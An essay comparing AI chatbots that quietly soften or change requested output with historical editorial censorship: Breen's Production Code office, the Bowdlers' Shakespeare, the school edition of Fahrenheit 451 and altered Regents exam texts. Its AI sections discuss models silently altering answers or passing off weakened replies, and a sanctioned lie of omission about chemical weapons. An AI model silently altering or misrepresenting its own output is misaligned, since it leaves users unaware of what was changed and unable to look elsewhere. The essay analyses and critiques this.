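# What the history of editorial censorship teaches about AI systems that alter rather than refuse

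## What it means to alter rather than refuse

Editorial censorship means changing a work to satisfy somebody else's rule or preference, rather than banning it. Nineteenth-century editors did this to books. For much of the twentieth century, American film studios and broadcasters did it to their own productions. Officials read the scripts, asked for changes, and let most films and programmes go out once the changes were made. Some AI systems now handle certain requests similarly. A chatbot may answer with a softened, shortened or redirected version of what the user asked for, sometimes without indicating the change.

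Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, uses this request as an example. The chatbot could simply reply "I can't help with that". OpenAI prefers a reply that first explains that the system can't write sexually explicit content, then gives a non-graphic story. A third possibility, which OpenAI's example does not include, is to give the same story without the explanation. The user then can't tell whether a rule kept the scene tame or the system just writes about sex this way, and so doesn't know whether it is worth looking elsewhere.

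Refusal means openly declining to produce or approve a work or an answer, in whole or in part. Alteration means delivering a work or an answer that has been changed to satisfy a rule or preference other than the author's or the user's. An alteration is silent if nobody tells the person relying on the result. OpenAI's preferred reply to the train request combines refusal and alteration, since it openly refuses the explicit part and delivers a changed version of the rest.

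Alteration comes in four kinds, which shade into one another:

- Deletion takes something out. A user wants a roommate advertisement that specifies "no white people", and the chatbot writes the advertisement without the exclusion.
- Substitution replaces one thing with another. The train story has a suggestive scene where the user wanted an explicit one.
- Addition puts in something nobody requested. A user wants an argument that Stalin was a good leader, and the chatbot prefaces it with the millions of deaths his regime caused.
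- Reframing changes what the whole appears to say. A user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, and the chatbot describes a vast public space where the founding of the People's Republic was declared in 1949.

All of these are OpenAI's own examples. The company approves of the roommate, train and Stalin replies but lists the Tiananmen reply as a violation, because it evades the question by omitting the 1989 protests and massacre. That reply could be entirely accurate, and a user who had never heard of those events would have no hint that anything was missing. OpenAI also rejects a bare refusal to discuss the square, though a user who is refused at least knows there is something to look up.

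In a companion example to the roommate advertisement, the user wants to exclude parents, and OpenAI wants the model to write the line as requested. Somebody has therefore judged which exclusions are acceptable. The recommended reply to the racial exclusion states that judgement openly by calling the exclusion discriminatory, so a user who disagrees can argue. If the model had silently dropped the line, the edit would have been a hidden value choice, meaning a contestable moral or political judgement made through an edit without being stated.

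Telling people that something changed, what changed and why are also separate disclosures, and an editor can make one without the others. English publications of the eighteenth century replaced the middle letters of names with dashes, so William Pitt became W——m P——t. This lowered the risk of a libel suit, and informed readers still knew whom the writer meant. The dashes showed exactly where letters had been removed but didn't explain why. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a similar division from the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. Under that document, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, and should not pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best, but it doesn't have to give its reasons.

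### Three tests for silent alteration

Plenty of ordinary help involves changing what somebody wrote or asked for, and a term that covered all of it would be useless. An alteration is silent only if it meets three conditions together:

1. Departure: the result differs from what the person asked for in a way that person would care about.
2. Outside cause: the difference comes from a rule or disposition that is not the person's own.
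3. No notice: nobody tells the person.

Rewording alone does not amount to a departure. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) draws on work led by the linguist Chafe, who argued that a paraphrase can change the grammatical form of the original and keep its essential truths. The departure condition is close to the threshold OpenAI uses for lying by omission, which it describes as deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Silent alteration is broader, because it also covers fiction, where truth is hardly the issue, and changes that nobody intended.

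A copy-editor who fixes grammar will usually fall outside the definition. The changes may well have an outside cause, since house style belongs to the publisher, but few authors care enough about their commas for the departure condition to hold, and many editors mark their changes anyway. The answer changes if the author made the "error" deliberately. An editor who turns a character's dialect into standard English and returns the text without marking the changes has silently altered the book, even with good intentions.

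OpenAI is stricter about alteration than most authors would be. When a user asks a model to transform a text, the model should change only what the user asked it to change. In one example, a piece of code is supposed to find the smallest number in a list, but it starts its search from zero, so it wrongly returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. The developer asks only for labels stating what type of data each variable holds, and wants the code back with no commentary. OpenAI counts quietly fixing the bug as a violation. In an ordinary chat, the model should still leave the bug in place, but point it out. So even an improvement can be a silent alteration if the developer was relying on the rest of the code staying the same.

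Suppose a translator at a business meeting hears "your offer is an insult" and says, in the other language, "we had hoped for more". If the insult would sound far harsher in the second language, some softening is accurate translation. Otherwise the change meets all the conditions for silent alteration, because the speaker would care about the difference, the translator chose to soften the remark, and nobody else in the room knows. The change may have saved the meeting, but whether that justifies it is a separate question from whether it was silent.

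The case is harder if the speaker had asked the translator beforehand to keep things civil. For the speaker, the softening no longer has an outside cause. But the listener, who relies on the translation to judge how angry the other side is, hears a milder sentence because of someone else's preference. The tests can give different answers for different people, so we have to apply them separately to each person who relies on the result.

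One can also evade the outside-cause condition by claiming that the change served what the person wanted deep down. According to the October 2026 edition of the Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of the person's. The model may raise a consideration the user has overlooked, such as the likely regret after sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has made. On that view, a guessed preference doesn't count as the person's own until the person agrees to it.

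The hardest case to classify is a chemistry teacher who explains a reaction but leaves out the step that makes it dangerous. The caution comes from the school or the teacher, so the omission has an outside cause. Whether students would care depends on what they want. Someone who wants to understand the reaction may lose little, while someone who tries it at home with incomplete instructions could lose a good deal. Much then depends on whether the teacher tells students about the omission. A teacher who says "I'm skipping a step here, for safety" has made an open partial refusal. OpenAI trains its models to do something similar, called safe-completion, which means giving the most helpful answer the safety policy allows. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) includes a reply by GPT-5 to a question about igniting fireworks material from a distance.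 The reply names the details it leaves out, including currents, battery types and wire lengths, and then discusses relevant safety standards.

Sometimes the form of a reply is enough to show that something has been withheld. In another of OpenAI's examples, a maths tutoring program has instructions not to give away solutions. When a student demands one, the program responds with a question about how to set up the equation, and the student can see that the solution isn't there. Leaving an omission unmentioned is riskier in the teacher's case, because an account of a chemical reaction with one step missing looks complete.

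Notice can also reveal what the teacher is protecting. A user who has half worked out how to make a chemical weapon might ask whether anyone combines certain substances in a certain order, and a refusal would confirm the guess. OpenAI therefore wants the model to reply that it is not aware of any such application, and openly labels this a lie of omission. The company expects such prompts to be extremely rare, and it generally ranks a refusal above a lie of omission and a lie of omission above an outright falsehood. This is probably the best case for silence, but it applies only when the notice itself would reveal dangerous information, which it would not in the train story.

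### Rules, habits and mistakes in a language model

The chatbots in these examples run on language models, which are programs that have learned patterns from a very large amount of text and use them to produce new text. A model's makers first shape its behaviour through training, which includes a later stage of tuning on conversations so that it responds like an assistant. The maker, or a business building a product on the model, can then place instructions ahead of the user's message, and users may not know these exist. In one of OpenAI's examples, an online shop instructs the model to steer customers who ask about competitors back to the shop's own goods. Companies can also use filters separate from the model to block particular requests.

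A departure from what the user asked for can therefore have different origins. The tame train story resulted from a public, written rule. The 2025 Model Spec barred erotica except in contexts such as science, history or art. Other departures have no rule behind them. If the people rating a model's answers during training tended to prefer gentle ones, the model might go easy on a bad manuscript even though nobody decided that it should. The outside-cause condition mentions dispositions as well as rules in order to include such side effects of training. Training also doesn't reproduce the written rules exactly. OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for measuring how well models follow it.

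Plain error is a different case. For *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite a collection of answers, keeping the meaning but reusing as few of the original words as possible. They checked 40 of the rewrites by hand and found 39 sound. The faulty one belonged to a question with a single correct answer, such as the name of a country, which left no room for rewording. A second model checked all 400 rewrites and marked nine as possibly faulty. A faulty answer would matter to anyone relying on it, and they would have had no warning. But the error would have come from the model carrying out the researchers' own instruction badly, not from an outside rule or leaning.

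It is often impossible to tell from one reply which of these origins is responsible. An oddly kind review of a manuscript could come from a rule, a habit or a misreading. Comparing many replies should help, because a rule or habit changes them in the same direction each time, while mistakes tend to vary, though some mistakes are systematic too. OpenAI has moved away from one version of the distinction. The 2025 Model Spec listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate risks. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 edition, which puts both under failures originating with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate. There is a practical reason to do so for silent alteration, because a company can tell users about a rule it wrote, or a habit it has measured, but not about a mistake it doesn't know about.

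### Three earlier regimes

Film and broadcasting in the United States developed edit-to-comply regimes, standing arrangements in which material is usually changed until it is acceptable and rarely banned outright. The gatekeeper is the person, office, company or system that must approve the material. Books are an older and looser precedent.

Expurgation is the removal or replacement of passages in a finished text that an editor judges offensive. Its best-known practitioners are Thomas Bowdler and his sister Henrietta, who published 20 of Shakespeare's plays as *The Family Shakespeare* in 1807, without the material they thought unfit for women and children. Henrietta probably did most of the 1807 editing. A complete set of 36 plays followed in 1818, and the family name became the verb *bowdlerise*. The Bowdlers had power only over their own edition. Shakespeare was long dead, and a reader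 who wanted the full text could get it from another publisher.

Hollywood's Production Code Administration (PCA) had far more leverage. The studios' trade association adopted a code of acceptable content in 1930, which filmmakers often ignored until the association set up the PCA in 1934 to enforce it. Joseph Breen ran the office until 1954, when Geoffrey Shurlock succeeded him. Its staff reviewed scripts as well as films. The PCA was a private office with no legal power, but it could keep a film out of most cinemas, which required its seal of approval, until ratings replaced the code in 1968. Writers and directors evaded the code by conveying forbidden meanings in forms the office would approve.

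Each television network had a standards and practices department that reviewed programmes before they aired. Because the network controlled the airtime, the department could cut material from a finished show. In February 1960, NBC's department cut a joke about a "W.C." from Jack Paar's *Tonight Show*. Broadcasters also had an industry-wide Television Code from 1952 to 1983, which they drew up partly to prevent a proposed government advisory board. About two-thirds of stations subscribed at first. Writers who foresaw an objection could drop the material before anyone asked, and this anticipatory self-censorship left no cut for anyone to find.

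## Negotiated changes under the Hollywood Production Code

### Why the studios preferred editing to bans

Hollywood's studios let one office edit their films partly because many official censors already did. Chicago passed the first film censorship ordinance in 1907, and after 1921 seven of the 48 states ran boards that could cut a film or ban it. Many towns and cities had boards too, usually under the police. Maltby, in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, writes that more than 60 per cent of the industry's domestic sales, and nearly all its foreign sales, came from places with official censors.

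The studios had little hope of beating these boards in court. In *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), the Supreme Court held that films were "a business, pure and simple" and not part of the press, so they lacked the constitutional protection that newspapers had. The Court did not reverse itself until 1952.

A ban cost a studio all its income from a territory, and cuts could be expensive too. Stars and Letters' *For Lord's Sake, don't let those bulbs stick out* (2022), which includes transcripts of studio correspondence, explains that boards had different rules, so a studio might have to pay for several versions of one film. Scenes were easy to remove from silent films, but cutting an early sound print put the voices out of step with the picture. Changing the script before filming avoided these problems and the cost of reshooting.

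The studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, which Will Hays ran from 1922 to 1945, therefore began by collecting censors' objections. Its 1927 list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls" combined the cuts that state and foreign censors usually made. The Production Code of 1930 expanded that list and opened with moral principles, written largely by Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest. The first principle was that no film should lower the moral standards of the people who saw it.

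At first a jury of studio production heads settled disputes over the Code, so producers judged one another. A Catholic campaign ended that arrangement in 1934. Joseph Breen, who already worked for the association, secretly helped the bishops organise the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to avoid indecent films. The only large boycott took place in Philadelphia, where Warner Bros., the most stubborn of the studios, owned many cinemas. Receipts there reportedly fell by 40 per cent. In June the association abolished the jury and put Breen in charge of the new Production Code Administration (PCA).

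The studios faced other threats besides the bishops. By the end of 1932 nearly forty religious and educational organisations had called for federal regulation of films. The biggest companies made and distributed films and owned cinemas, and they worried that hostile politicians would use antitrust law to split up these businesses. Maltby thinks these commercial fears mattered more than film content. The pressure also outlasted the boycott. *Brno Lecture 6* reports that 48 measures affecting the industry, most of them hostile, were before 13 state legislatures in early 1936.

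The studios complied with the Code only patchily before 1934, and least where they most needed money. In the popular version of this history, they ignored it until that year. The film historian Thomas Doherty largely accepts this version in his introduction to Primary Source Media's *Hollywood and the Production Code* (2006), a guide to the PCA's files. Maltby argues that the industry exaggerated the break to convince its critics that it had reformed. He has some good evidence. The Code had already reduced the censor boards' cuts by 30 to 50 per cent, and the gangster film *Scarface* went through four reconstructions before it passed in May 1932. But in September of that year Jason Joy, who administered the Code before Breen, counted 24 films about illicit sex among the 111 in production.

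### From script to seal

The procedure after 1934 usually ran as follows:

1. The studio sent the PCA a script, in confidence. The rules, as Film Daily (1945) printed them, applied to every member company and to anyone distributing a film through one. Studios also sent song lyrics and, for some films, photographs of actresses in costume.
2. PCA staff read the script, discussed it with Breen at a morning meeting and sent comments within 72 hours.
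3. Their letter listed the objections. It went out under Breen's signature whoever had drafted it, which made it harder for studios to lobby for a lenient reader.
4. The studio accepted some changes and contested others. Writers commonly left in material they expected to lose, so that they had something to trade.
5. The studio sent revised material and the office replied again. On a difficult project this could go on for years.
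6. Staff watched the finished film before the negative went to the laboratory for printing. If they objected, they had to state in writing which theme, treatment or incident broke the Code.
7. If they were satisfied, the office issued a numbered certificate, and the studio put the PCA's seal on every print.

Only the office's last decision, on the finished film, was binding. The office couldn't forbid a script, and everything it wrote earlier was advice, although Breen often phrased it as an order. A studio that ignored the advice risked paying for a film it couldn't release.

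The association's members had agreed not to distribute a film without a seal, and they controlled many of the most valuable cinemas. There was also a $25,000 fine, which Maltby calls window dressing. Nobody ever tried to collect it, and doing so would probably have broken antitrust law. The real penalty was losing access to those cinemas, but it had limits. In 1953 the director Otto Preminger and United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about seduction, without a seal. According to the chapter *Censorship and Self-Regulation*, many cinemas refused the film, but it broke box-office records where it played.

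A producer who thought the PCA was wrong could appeal to the association's board of directors in New York, whose decision was final.

The studio's producers received each objection in writing and could argue against it, so these alterations were not hidden from the studio. Cinema-goers saw only the seal, from which they could learn that the film had passed but not what had been changed. Studio staff knew more, and in September 1934 Breen complained that they and the actors' friends were hissing the seal at previews.

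The Production Code Administration kept its letters, and the Margaret Herrick Library's *Motion Picture Association of America. Production Code Administration records* describes files on more than 19,500 film properties. The files seldom include scripts and can't record deals made only in conversation, but they often show who wanted a change and what happened next.

### Breen's letter on *The Front Page*

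On 24 August 1939 Breen wrote to Harry Cohn, the head of Columbia Pictures, about a remake of *The Front Page*, a newspaper comedy that Howard Hughes had filmed in 1931. Columbia released the remake as *His Girl Friday*. Maltby chose the letter because it was ordinary. Breen found the script acceptable with a few exceptions, and most of those came from somebody else's rules:

| In the script | Who might object | What Breen wrote |
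|---|---|---|
| A condemned man, Earl Williams, who seems insane | British film censors | They would not approve any insane character |
| A gallows scene | States and countries without the death penalty | Film a "protection shot", since they nearly always cut such scenes |
| Talk of "production for use only" and ending the profit system | State, city and foreign censors | They were likely to cut it |
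| The word "lousy" | The PCA | Remove it |
| Any suggestion that Mollie Malloy is a prostitute | The PCA | Remove it |
| An unflattering picture of newspapers | Journalists | It might cause serious offence (in a separate letter) |

Five days later Breen met the producer, Sam Briskin, and the director, Howard Hawks, and they settled matters amiably. They agreed to a substitution, making Williams "a confused soul" instead of an insane man, and a deletion, removing the drunken newspapermen from the story. Breen had only warned that censors might cut the talk about "production for use". Hawks kept it, and it is prominent in the finished film.

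The newspapermen are the most revealing item, because the Code had no rule against showing journalists drunk. But newspaper publishers and editors had complained about earlier films, and the association did not want to antagonise people who could campaign for regulation. Maltby calls this "industry policy", and it reached the studio from the same office, over the same signature, as the moral rules. After 1934 Breen's letters often blurred the difference, so a producer might not know which objections could keep a film from getting its seal.

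The association worried about this too. In July 1938 the Justice Department sued the major companies under antitrust law, alleging among other things that they used the Code to restrict the whole industry. That month Hays's assistant Francis Harmon advised that the PCA separate its rulings from its advice. That may be why Breen put the newspapers in a letter of their own.

### Wrongdoing, if the plot punished it

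Cutting lines or scenes could not resolve every complaint. In October 1932 the Jesuit weekly *America* attacked *Possessed* and *Back Street*, two films about women living as mistresses, for leading audiences to approve of what the women did. The magazine conceded that neither film had an objectionable line or a suggestive scene, so any remedy had to involve changing the plot.

The remedy was "compensating moral values". Irving Thalberg, the MGM producer who chaired the studios' drafting committee, had used the phrase to mean only that a borderline film should include something wholesome. Joy understood it in much the same way, and thought the effect of the whole picture should count for more than any single incident. Under Breen, it became almost a rule that the plot must either punish the guilty or reveal that the sympathetic characters were innocent.

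The office applied this at the script stage, sometimes in detail. In April 1933 Joy's successor, James Wingate, told the studio RKO that *Bed of Roses* needed retribution and regeneration to balance its flattering picture of an "unscrupulous adventuress". In 1935 Breen set conditions for stories about kidnapping. The victim could not be a child, the kidnapping could not be the main theme, and the film could not show how the kidnappers did it. The kidnappers had to be punished and could not profit.

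This was alteration by addition and reframing, as defined earlier. It had an advantage over a list of banned subjects, because a film that shows adultery ending badly has to show, or at least imply, the adultery. Doherty observes that a film under Breen had to end morally but not necessarily happily, and he gives *Casablanca* as one example.

An ending probably cannot compensate for the story before it. In 1932 Joy noticed that studios were following the letter of the Code while defeating its purpose. *Blonde Venus*, for instance, presented prostitution as a mother's sacrifice, so an audience could sympathise with her however the film ended. Adding morality could also damage the work. *Ann Vickers* (1933) was adapted from a Sinclair Lewis novel about a woman who defies convention. Breen insisted on a clear distinction between right and wrong, and Maltby judged that the changes made the film's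 theme confused and self-contradictory.

### *Double Indemnity* from 1935 to 1944

James M. Cain's *Double Indemnity* is about an insurance salesman and a married woman who murder her husband for the insurance money. Louis B. Mayer of MGM submitted it to the PCA in 1935, before it ran as a magazine serial in 1936 (Library of Congress, 2022). According to notes from the PCA's files on TCM's *Double Indemnity* page, Breen replied in October 1935 that the story violated the Code and that the office would almost certainly have to reject the film. He objected that the murderers cheated the law and died by their own hands, that the story treated adultery improperly, and that it showed the killing in detail. Warner Bros. and Columbia received copies of the letter, and none of the three studios made the film.

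Paramount received a copy too, in March 1943. Billy Wilder and the crime novelist Raymond Chandler wrote an adaptation anyway, and in September Breen replied that the part he had read appeared acceptable. His remaining objections were small by comparison. He required the bath towel that the wife, Phyllis, wears when she first appears to reach below her knees. He also urged the studio to fade out once the killers had taken the body from the car, because the script described the disposal of the body in too much detail.

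Wilder was still deciding between the ending now in the film and one in which the salesman, Walter Neff, dies in a gas chamber. Chandler's own copy of the script, on the Grolier Club's *Double Indemnity* page, is dated 25 September 1943 and ends with the execution. In December Breen called the details "unduly gruesome" and predicted that censor boards would cut them. Shooting had finished on 24 November, so it was too late to save any money.

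Wilder removed the execution after previews, but it isn't clear that Breen was the reason. According to the Grolier Club, the ending seemed too harsh for the public. TCM's notes cite later sources saying that Wilder cut the scene, over Chandler's protests, because it didn't suit the film he had in mind. Breen had called it "very questionable", a milder response than refusing a seal. A cut that follows an objection in the file was not necessarily caused by it.

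Breen's office conceded more than Paramount did. It had told four studios that the story broke the Code, but it then passed a film centred on adultery and murder for money. Paramount gave up the double suicide. Instead, Phyllis shoots Neff, he kills her, and he records a full confession before collapsing on his way out of the building. The crime fails and the murderers are punished, so the plot supplies the compensating values that Breen had found missing in 1935.

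The PCA probably reversed its position because it was now judging the treatment more than the subject. In March 1943 it was still sending out its letter of 1935, but by September it had an adaptation to read. The war may also have made the office more tolerant of grim stories. Cain did not object to what Hollywood had done with his salesman. After a Los Angeles premiere, he wrote to Fred MacMurray, who played Neff, praising the tragedy MacMurray had found in the character.

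### Appeal, and the word "damn"

Breen could bargain over how a film treated adultery, but he had less freedom where the Code named a particular word. Its profanity clause listed "damn", which was a problem for David O. Selznick, the producer of *Gone with the Wind*, because Rhett Butler's famous parting line in the novel used the word. Selznick's side expected trouble, as Ransom Center Magazine's *#Franklymydear, we want your best line* (2014) notes, and had substitutes available. The Los Angeles Times (1996) lists several, including "I don't give a hoot" and "My indifference is boundless".

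UMSL's *David O. Selznick and Gone with the Wind* includes a memo that Selznick wrote about the line on 20 September 1939 but did not send. On 20 October he wrote to Hays, in a letter reprinted in *David Selznick Gives a Damn*. He accepted that Breen had no power under the Code to allow the word, but argued that preview audiences had enjoyed the line, that millions of readers were looking forward to it, and that Butler was not using the word as a curse.

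Selznick therefore appealed to people who could change the rule. David P. Hayes's *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1968)* (2008) lists an amendment to the Code on 1 November, twelve days after the letter, and the film opened that December with the line intact. The Los Angeles Times adds that Selznick first obtained assurances about the seal and that he paid a $5,000 fine. The fine is doubtful, because Maltby found that the association never tried to collect the penalty it had adopted in 1934, which was also five times as large. It would also have been odd for the association to punish Selznick for a word it had agreed to let him use.

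Few producers had Selznick's advantages, and the board was not neutral. In October 1935, Breen expected Paramount to appeal against his refusal to approve two old Mae West films for re-release, so he wrote to Hays in advance that showing them would be "a tragedy".

An appeal could also help a producer even if it was never decided. In 1955 MGM's Dore Schary scheduled an appeal over *Tea and Sympathy*, a play about a schoolboy whose classmates suspect him of being homosexual. Geoffrey Shurlock, Breen's successor, had seen no way to film it under the Code, but he resumed negotiations and approved a revised script that August. Other producers were releasing or planning films without seals at the time, which probably weakened Shurlock's position. In the mid-1960s the board overruled him on *The Pawnbroker* and *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*, shortly before ratings replaced the Code.

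### How often the office refused

No published rejection rate seems to exist, but outright refusals were clearly uncommon. *Censorship and Self-Regulation* calls refusals of a seal very rare, and Maltby calls rejections of scripts relatively rare. When Breen rejected the script for *Killers on Parole* in August 1935, he told Universal that it broke so many provisions that he could hardly believe the studio had seriously meant to film it. Shurlock later described the office's business as "granting seals".

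The association estimated that by 1938, 98 per cent of the films playing in American cinemas had a seal. The Primary Source Media guide to the collection mentions hundreds of uncompleted projects out of nearly twenty thousand. If the PCA had been responsible for all of those, it would have stopped at most about one project in twenty. The true share must be lower, since studios abandon films for many other reasons.

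Neither figure measures how much the Code kept off the screen. The 98 per cent leaves out films that studios never made. Breen reported in August 1934, a month after enforcement tightened, that he had never seen such a high proportion of suitable scripts. The studios had stopped submitting difficult ones. A low refusal rate can result from either a lenient office or a strict one whose rules everybody has learned.

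### Censorship or self-regulation?

Historians disagree about how to describe the PCA's role. In *Hollywood Censored* (1994), Gregory Black argued that Breen and his Catholic allies imposed their morality on film-makers and kept honest treatment of social questions off the screen. Maltby, Lea Jacobs and Ruth Vasey see the PCA as a normal part of making films. Maltby compares the Code to the conventions of a genre such as the Western. Jacobs emphasises the constant negotiation over how explicit a film could be, while Vasey emphasises the ambiguity that let producers deny having meant anything improper.

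There is plenty of evidence that the studios and the PCA bargained. Breen and Columbia settled *The Front Page* in five days, the PCA came to accept *Double Indemnity* after first judging it impossible, and shots that the office had objected to often survived. The studios also paid for the PCA and had their own reasons to want it. When the PCA asked Warner Bros. to change one word of a song in *Gold Diggers of 1937*, a Warner Bros. executive understood that the change would protect the whole number from the censor boards. The foreword to the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America's *A Code to Govern the Making of Motion and Talking Pictures* (1934) called the rules "self-imposed". This description was publicity, but it was also true for the association's member companies.

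Black's side can cite complaints from people who worked under the rules. Selznick called the Code "insane and inane and outmoded". In 1937 Hal Wallis, the head of production at Warner Bros., complained about "silly letters from the Breen office", though his solution was to invite the staff over and talk them out of their demands. The antitrust suit of 1938 is stronger evidence. It alleged that the major companies were using the Code to censor the entire industry, including smaller competitors who might have won audiences with more daring films. Independent producers who needed the majors' cinemas had to follow rules they had not imposed on themselves.

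The two sides may be closer than their vocabulary suggests. Flinders University Library, whose archive project Maltby and Vasey lead, published a history of the association that says people have exaggerated Breen's personal control but still describes the PCA's work as "market censorship". Much of the remaining disagreement depends on who counts as a film-maker. Breen's letters normally went to a producer or a studio's liaison officer, seldom to the director, and still less often to the writer. Studio executives could bargain with the office and appeal over its head. A writer under contract usually learned the result from an employer who had already agreed to it, so for the writer even a negotiated change was an order.

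## Expurgated editions of finished books

Breen's office dealt mostly with films before they were made, and the studios could argue with it. An expurgator starts from a finished book. The author is often dead or unaware of the changes, and readers may have no other copy to compare with the expurgated one. How far the edition misleads them then depends largely on what the editor or publisher tells them.

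### The Bowdlers' Shakespeare

Thomas Bowdler told readers on the title page of his 1818 Shakespeare that "nothing is added to the original text", but that he had left out whatever a person could not decently read aloud in a family (quoted in Senate House Library's *The Family Shakespeare*). His sister Henrietta had said much the same in the preface to the anonymous 1807 edition. She wanted to remove anything that could justly offend "the religious and virtuous mind" (quoted in Golda Meir Library's *The Family Shakespeare*).

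The Bowdlers got the idea for their expurgated Shakespeare from their father, who skipped or changed passages as he read the plays aloud to the family. His children heard *Hamlet* and *Othello* with no reason to suspect that anything was missing. According to Yarn's *The sanitized Shakespeare of Mary Lamb and Henrietta Bowdler*, the introduction to their edition explains that they wanted to reproduce those readings in print. The Bowdlers thus told buyers about a practice their father had kept silent, but a daughter who only heard the book read aloud might know no more about the changes than Henrietta once had.

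Noel Perrin, author of the history of expurgation *Dr. Bowdler's Legacy* (1969), estimated that Henrietta cut about ten per cent of Shakespeare's words. UNC Libraries' *Henrietta, the Woman Behind Bowdlerism* (2013) describes how she removed all the drunken Porter's lines from *Macbeth*, so he appears without speaking. Thomas restored the speech in 1818 but shortened it so much that it hardly makes sense.

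Thomas also rewrote lines. In the first scene of *Othello*, Iago tells Desdemona's father that "your daughter and the Moor are now making the beast with two backs". In the 1818 edition he says only, "Your daughter and the Moor are now together." Thomas added the word "together", so the claim to have added nothing was not quite true.

The claim would have been truer of his sister Henrietta's edition. *Perrin 1969*, Trettien's reading notes on Perrin's book, records Perrin's finding that she replaced almost nothing: "She just cut." But she did depart from her stated aim by removing scenes she found dull. A reader who trusted her preface would have assumed that a missing scene was indecent, when she might only have found it dull. Thomas restored many of these scenes, but he also cut hundreds of passages she had left alone.

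Henrietta left out notes because she meant the text for family reading. Her readers knew that she had cut the plays, and roughly why, but without notes they did not know where. An editor could tell readers more. In the earlier Bell's Shakespeare, Francis Gentleman had printed indecent passages in italics as a signal to skip them.

Some contemporaries thought even a general announcement was too much. Charles and Mary Lamb's *Tales from Shakespeare*, a set of prose retellings, also came out in 1807, with a preface telling girls to read parts of the plays only when they were older. Yarn quotes a reviewer who complained that this would just make them curious. The women in Emily Dickinson's Shakespeare club also worried about drawing attention to such passages, but this led them to reject expurgation. When the men offered to mark out anything "questionable" in every copy, the women refused and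 said they would read everything.

An editor who wants to avoid arousing curiosity can keep quiet about the cuts. According to Trettien's notes, the editors of the New Hudson Shakespeare of 1909 expurgated the plays without saying so.

### *Fahrenheit 451*

Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451* (1953) describes a future in which firemen burn books. In January 1967 its publisher, Ballantine Books, published a version for high schools under the imprint Bal-Hi. Ballantine told Bradbury about the imprint, then changed his text without involving him.

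In a bibliography of the printings of *Fahrenheit 451*, Barrett (2011) reports that the editors deleted or replaced about 100 words and phrases in a book of some 50,000 words. Bradbury later gave the figure as 75 "separate sections", but he may have been counting passages instead of individual changes. Either way, the editors probably altered at most about one per cent of the text, compared with a tenth for Henrietta Bowdler.

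Most of the changes removed swearing, but Barrett could find no consistent rule behind them. The editors kept "Caesarian" but took out "navel", and they deleted "to hell with it" from a sentence in which they left "your sex and heroin". Where the fire chief, Beatty, talks about people wanting their navels kept clean, the school text has "ears", which makes little sense. Barrett argues that even small cuts could affect the story, because without the profanity it is harder to see the growing anger of the hero, Guy Montag, which drives the plot.

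The school text then displaced the full one for about three years, according to Barrett's list of printings. Ballantine printed the school edition ten times between 1967 and 1973, alongside the ordinary paperback, and went on printing the full text until at least December 1975. In March and April 1976 it used the school text for a book-club issue and then for the ordinary paperback, apparently by accident. These copies had no Bal-Hi label or note to teachers. Ballantine's later paperbacks had the same text until the company reset the book in 1979, so adults who bought a new copy in those years got the version meant for schools. Reason's *Fahrenheit 451 Was Once Sanitized for Public Schools* (2022) repeats the popular account that Ballantine published only the Bal-Hi version from 1973 until 1979, a longer period than Barrett's list supports.

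Nobody seems to have noticed the changes until students and teachers at two high schools compared their classroom copies with earlier printings and wrote to Bradbury. He responded with a coda to the 1979 edition, reprinted in Cato Institute's *Censoring Ray Bradbury*, in which he wrote, "There is more than one way to burn a book," and said people who disliked his stories should write their own. He argued that every group, including Baptists, Zen Buddhists and Republicans, feels entitled to remove the page it dislikes, and that if editors oblige them all, the books end up empty. Beatty gives the same explanation in the novel for how the burning began.

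Bradbury had good reasons for complaining about editors. Another publisher had recently asked to reprint his story "The Fog Horn" in a school reader without its description of a lighthouse beam as a "God-Light". But pressure from organised groups doesn't explain the Bal-Hi cuts very well. Barrett attributes them to Ballantine's hope that school boards would adopt the book, and neither his account nor Bradbury's mentions a group that asked for them. The editors were guessing at what somebody might object to. They told nobody about the cuts, so they couldn't find out whether they had guessed correctly.

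### The New York Regents examinations

Students in New York State had to pass the Regents examination in English to graduate from most public high schools. In 2002 Jeanne Heifetz, whose stepdaughter was a high school senior, recognized a passage on one exam from a book she owned, though the exam attributed it to a speech by the writer Anne Lamott. She checked the book and found that the examiners had changed the text, including by cutting the line "She's gay!"

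Heifetz then checked ten papers from the previous three years. Kleinfield (2002), in *The Elderly Man and the Sea?*, a front-page report for the *New York Times*, gave her results. The papers contained 30 passages. She found significant changes in 19 and minor ones in four, while five were intact and she didn't check the other two. Only once had the examiners used an ellipsis to show a cut. Heifetz was campaigning against high-stakes testing, and the line between "significant" and "minor" was her own. The state's education department did not dispute that it altered passages, however, and the examples are easy to judge:

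- In a passage by Isaac Bashevis Singer, "Most Jewish women" became "Most women", and every other mention of Judaism disappeared too.
- Annie Dillard's memoir describes her childhood visits to a library in a black neighbourhood, where she was almost the only white visitor. The examiners removed the references to race.
- Kofi Annan, the United Nations secretary general, had praised California's "wine and seafood" in a speech. On the exam he praised only the seafood.
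- In Chekhov's story "The Upheaval", a rich woman who has lost a brooch has her household staff strip-searched. The examiners cut the search, then asked students to use the story in an essay on human dignity.
- John Holt explained why Suzuki violin teaching differs between Japan and the United States. The examiners cut some of his reasons, then asked questions about the differences.

In the last two cases, the changes spoiled the passages and could also affect students' answers. Students who relied on the printed text had less evidence than Chekhov or Holt had provided and couldn't know it, while anyone who remembered the original might have written about a scene the exam had left out.

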